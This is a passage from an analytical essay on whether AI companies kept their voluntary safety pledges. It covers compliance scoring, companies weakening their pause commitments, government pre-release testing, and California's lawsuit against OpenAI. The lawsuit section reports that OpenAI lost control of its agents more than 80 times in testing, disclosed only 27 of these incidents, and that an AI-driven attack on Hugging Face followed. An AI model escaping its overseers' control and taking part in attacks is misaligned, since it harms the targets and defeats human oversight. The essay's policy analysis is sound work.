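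Keeping a promise can also protect a company, because its records may persuade a jury that it was careful. Kierans and colleagues think that thorough documentation reduces legal risk for responsible developers. But Ramakrishnan worries that developers may avoid looking for new dangers for fear of creating evidence against themselves, a concern also raised in the 2023 expert workshop. He concludes that governments or neutral experts need the power to check whether developers are investigating risks properly.

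### California's lawsuit and the federal investigation

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled people by publicly assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own policies. It also argues that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack because it had publicly warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years.

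The attorney general brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Neither law is specific to AI. The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of related profits. It also wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

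According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court also counted misleading statements to individual customers, but the court orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

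OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major laboratory had found. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. The public nuisance claim is also uncertain, since states have had mixed results using the same theory against makers of lead paint and opioids.

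The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation became public on 30 September 2026, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). In October, the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios later reported that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

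An investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order requiring the company to change its conduct and seek fines if the company then violates the order.

Both cases give a company's lawyers another reason to prefer vague wording in future pledges. Lawyers may also advise a company to publish fewer warnings and incident reports, although these help other developers avoid the same mistakes. This is an argument for requiring disclosure by law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so they cannot reduce their legal risk by withholding one, although they can still write a vague one.

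## How far companies kept the pledges they did make

Adding audits or whistleblower protection to the pledges would have changed little if companies ignored what they signed. Several groups have checked how far the signatories kept their promises, mostly by reading what the companies published.

### The White House commitments

For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories on their public record up to the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers, and gave a point only if the company's own documents showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They disagreed on 117, partly because the commitments were vague, and the whole team settled those cases.

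The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which joined last, scored lowest, at 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies without such models received full marks |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities; five reported safety evaluations |
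| Research on societal risks | 55% | Two showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; two shared non-public information with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Eight used outside testers; two covered every risk on the list |
| AI for major social problems | 35% | None showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
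| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten scored zero |

The paper gives two averages for model weights because it scores Palantir inconsistently, with zero in one place and full marks in another.

Companies seem to have done least where a promise brought them little commercial benefit. Every company published its models' capabilities, which helps to sell them. Only five published safety evaluations, which takes more work and may embarrass the company. Outsiders can check both equally easily, so visibility does not explain the difference. Nor does it explain the low score for bug bounties, since a bounty only works if people know about it.

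The scores are a poor test of whether companies also neglected promises that outsiders could not observe. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published no description of it, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Some promises, such as protecting model weights, also hardly applied to signatories that mostly did not develop models.

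The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed what companies did. A company that already ran a red team in 2023 earned the same point as one that set up a team because of the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommended that future signatories publish a report six months after signing to explain what they had changed.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul signatories' promise to publish a safety framework was much easier to check because it had a deadline, the Paris summit in February 2025. Only four companies had published one by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Twelve had done so by March 2025, a month after the deadline, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of the twelve were among the sixteen original signatories.

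The deadline probably helped, since the number of published frameworks tripled in six months. Progress then stopped, and in December 2025 METR still counted twelve frameworks from the twenty companies that had signed by then. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having published none. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The twelve frameworks came from nine of the eleven American signatories and three of the nine from other countries.

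A company could publish a framework without keeping its whole pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not fully met the Seoul commitments, and gave none of them a grade above B-. One reason may be that the Seoul text covers halting both development and deployment, but only six of the twelve frameworks METR compared set conditions for both. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

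In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria to compare twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, and the researchers assessed written commitments rather than companies' conduct. But a company that matched its peers' best written commitments on every criterion would have scored 54%.

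The gap between the median and the best practice was widest for governance, which includes risk officers, board committees and audits. Banks and nuclear operators have long used these, so Stelling and colleagues suggested that AI companies had simply not adopted them. The gap was narrowest for analysing risks, where suitable methods may not exist yet. The wide gap in governance is further evidence against the idea that audits were left out of the commitments because they weren't ready. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance although no law required them.

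### Companies that loosened their terms

Some companies later weakened their published frameworks.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Commits to outside red-teaming of safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately | Says it "may" give outside red-teamers unredacted publications and "may" notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Gives a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration | Removes the figure, and allows comparison with competitors' risks when deciding on deployment |
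| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | Commits to pausing unilaterally if safeguards are inadequate | Removes the unilateral commitment |

Anthropic made its change in February 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and published detailed reasons for it. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, although the Seoul signatories had agreed to explain such changes publicly.

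By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They were four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained both halting conditions. Some said their decision to pause would depend on their competitors. The Seoul promise makes no exception for what competitors do, although each company can set its own thresholds.

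Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received the lowest grade, objected that the index penalizes companies that release open models. The grades may therefore reflect the reviewers' priorities, but anyone can compare the documents to check how the pause commitments changed.

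The companies have a serious argument for making a pause conditional. If the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. For the same reason, individual promises are a weak way to obtain a pause, since each company can wait for the others. A law that applied to every company in a country would remove that excuse among them, but they could still wait for foreign competitors.

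### Voluntary testing by governments

At the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that governments and leading AI companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* says that leading companies had also agreed to partner with the institute. No public text appears to specify which models the companies would share, or how long before release.

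In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK AI Safety Institute access to their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. The AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report noted that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta told Politico that companies could not go through separate procedures in every country.

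UK AISI gave a more positive account, saying it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. Both accounts could be accurate, since one company's cooperation would have been enough for one test. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs also found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models, and asked the next government to name any developers that had refused.

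Companies that gave the institute access were not legally bound to change or delay a product because of its findings, according to people close to the companies cited in a February 2024 Financial Times report relayed by China Daily.

The companies cooperated better when they signed agreements with specific terms. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but continued the testing. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the center has agreements with major developers covering cyber, biological and chemical risks.

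President Trump expanded this approach on 2 June 2026 with an executive order that asks developers to submit certain advanced models for federal review 30 days before release. He had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but withdrew it over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signed order does not require a licence or clearance (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

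Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI said within days that it would take part. By late June, the White House was pressing Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others in submitting models, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

Much less is known about how the reviews work. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that the administration had finished a framework for them at the start of August, but that an official gave no details of its contents. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it on 10 September. Without the framework, outsiders could not tell which models qualified, what officials would do about a dangerous result, or whether a company had complied.

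Just before the administration finished the framework, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) questioned whether the reviews were really voluntary. Companies had some reason to doubt that they were, because in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. A developer might submit its next model for review partly to avoid similar treatment.

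### Would a longer pledge have changed conduct?

Of the five omitted proposals, a promise to undergo audits would probably have made the most difference, because auditors could have checked whether companies kept their other promises. An auditor with inside access to a company could have found out whether it protected its model weights, which Wang and colleagues could not determine from public documents. But a company could have dropped the audits when they became inconvenient, as xAI dropped its commitment to outside red-teaming after six months.

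The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers could have made those employees more willing to warn a regulator. It would not have forced managers to listen, and in most places the regulator would have had little power to act.

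Audits, one of the five proposals missing from the earlier pledges, became a voluntary commitment at the end of September 2026, three years after the first White House text. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. They promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, outside assessments, and a board-level committee to review reports on the controls.

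Trump called the new pledge "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, a weakness it shares with the earlier pledges. Duball describes the requirements for outside assessment as broad. A company might satisfy them with an audit of its paperwork, and it is too early to know what kind of assessments the signatories will commission.

### Did the pledges help or delay law?

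The simplest defence of the pledges is that they were made quickly. The White House announced the first one eleven weeks after meeting the chief executives in May 2023, whereas California's SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026. That pledge also remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's executive order.

Another defence of voluntary pledges is that they can cross borders. Sunak called it "a world first" for so many companies from different parts of the globe to accept the same terms at Seoul, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. No national legislature could have imposed those terms on developers in China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. But none of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025),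 and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in July 2026.

The best argument for the pledges is that they spread practices that legislators later used. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) explains that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. California and the EU then built legal duties around similar documents. The prospect of enforcement seems to have improved the frameworks, since the Future of Life Institute reported that five leading developers published fuller ones as the American and European deadlines approached.

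The laws are also vague in some of the same ways as the pledges. SB 53 allows penalties for large developers that break their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that says it "may" pause development can continue without breaking its promise.

Critics argue that pledges let governments appear to act while postponing harder decisions. Britain is the most plausible example, because it hosted one summit, co-hosted the next and still has no frontier AI law. Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024) gave arguments for and against waiting. Waiting would let Britain learn from the EU's experience with an untested law. But a law would take a year or longer to pass, and ChatGPT had gone from a niche research area to mass use in a similar time. Because legislation is slow, governments have reason to seek pledges quickly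 and start drafting a law at the same time.

The Biden administration issued binding reporting rules three months after companies made the 2023 commitments. The EU finished its AI Act during the same period, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 a few months after the Seoul commitments. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill but did not give the companies' pledges as a reason. These cases count against the idea that pledges generally stop governments from legislating, though some laws might have come sooner or been stronger without the pledges.

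The September 2026 pledge gives the critics a better case. Duball calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose, and quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center arguing that only regulation, robust liability and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm. The Senate talks had already stalled over who should test models before the pledge, but it could make them harder to revive if the administration argues that companies are already regulating themselves. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the pledge was only "a start", much as the Biden White House had said of its own pledge in 2023.
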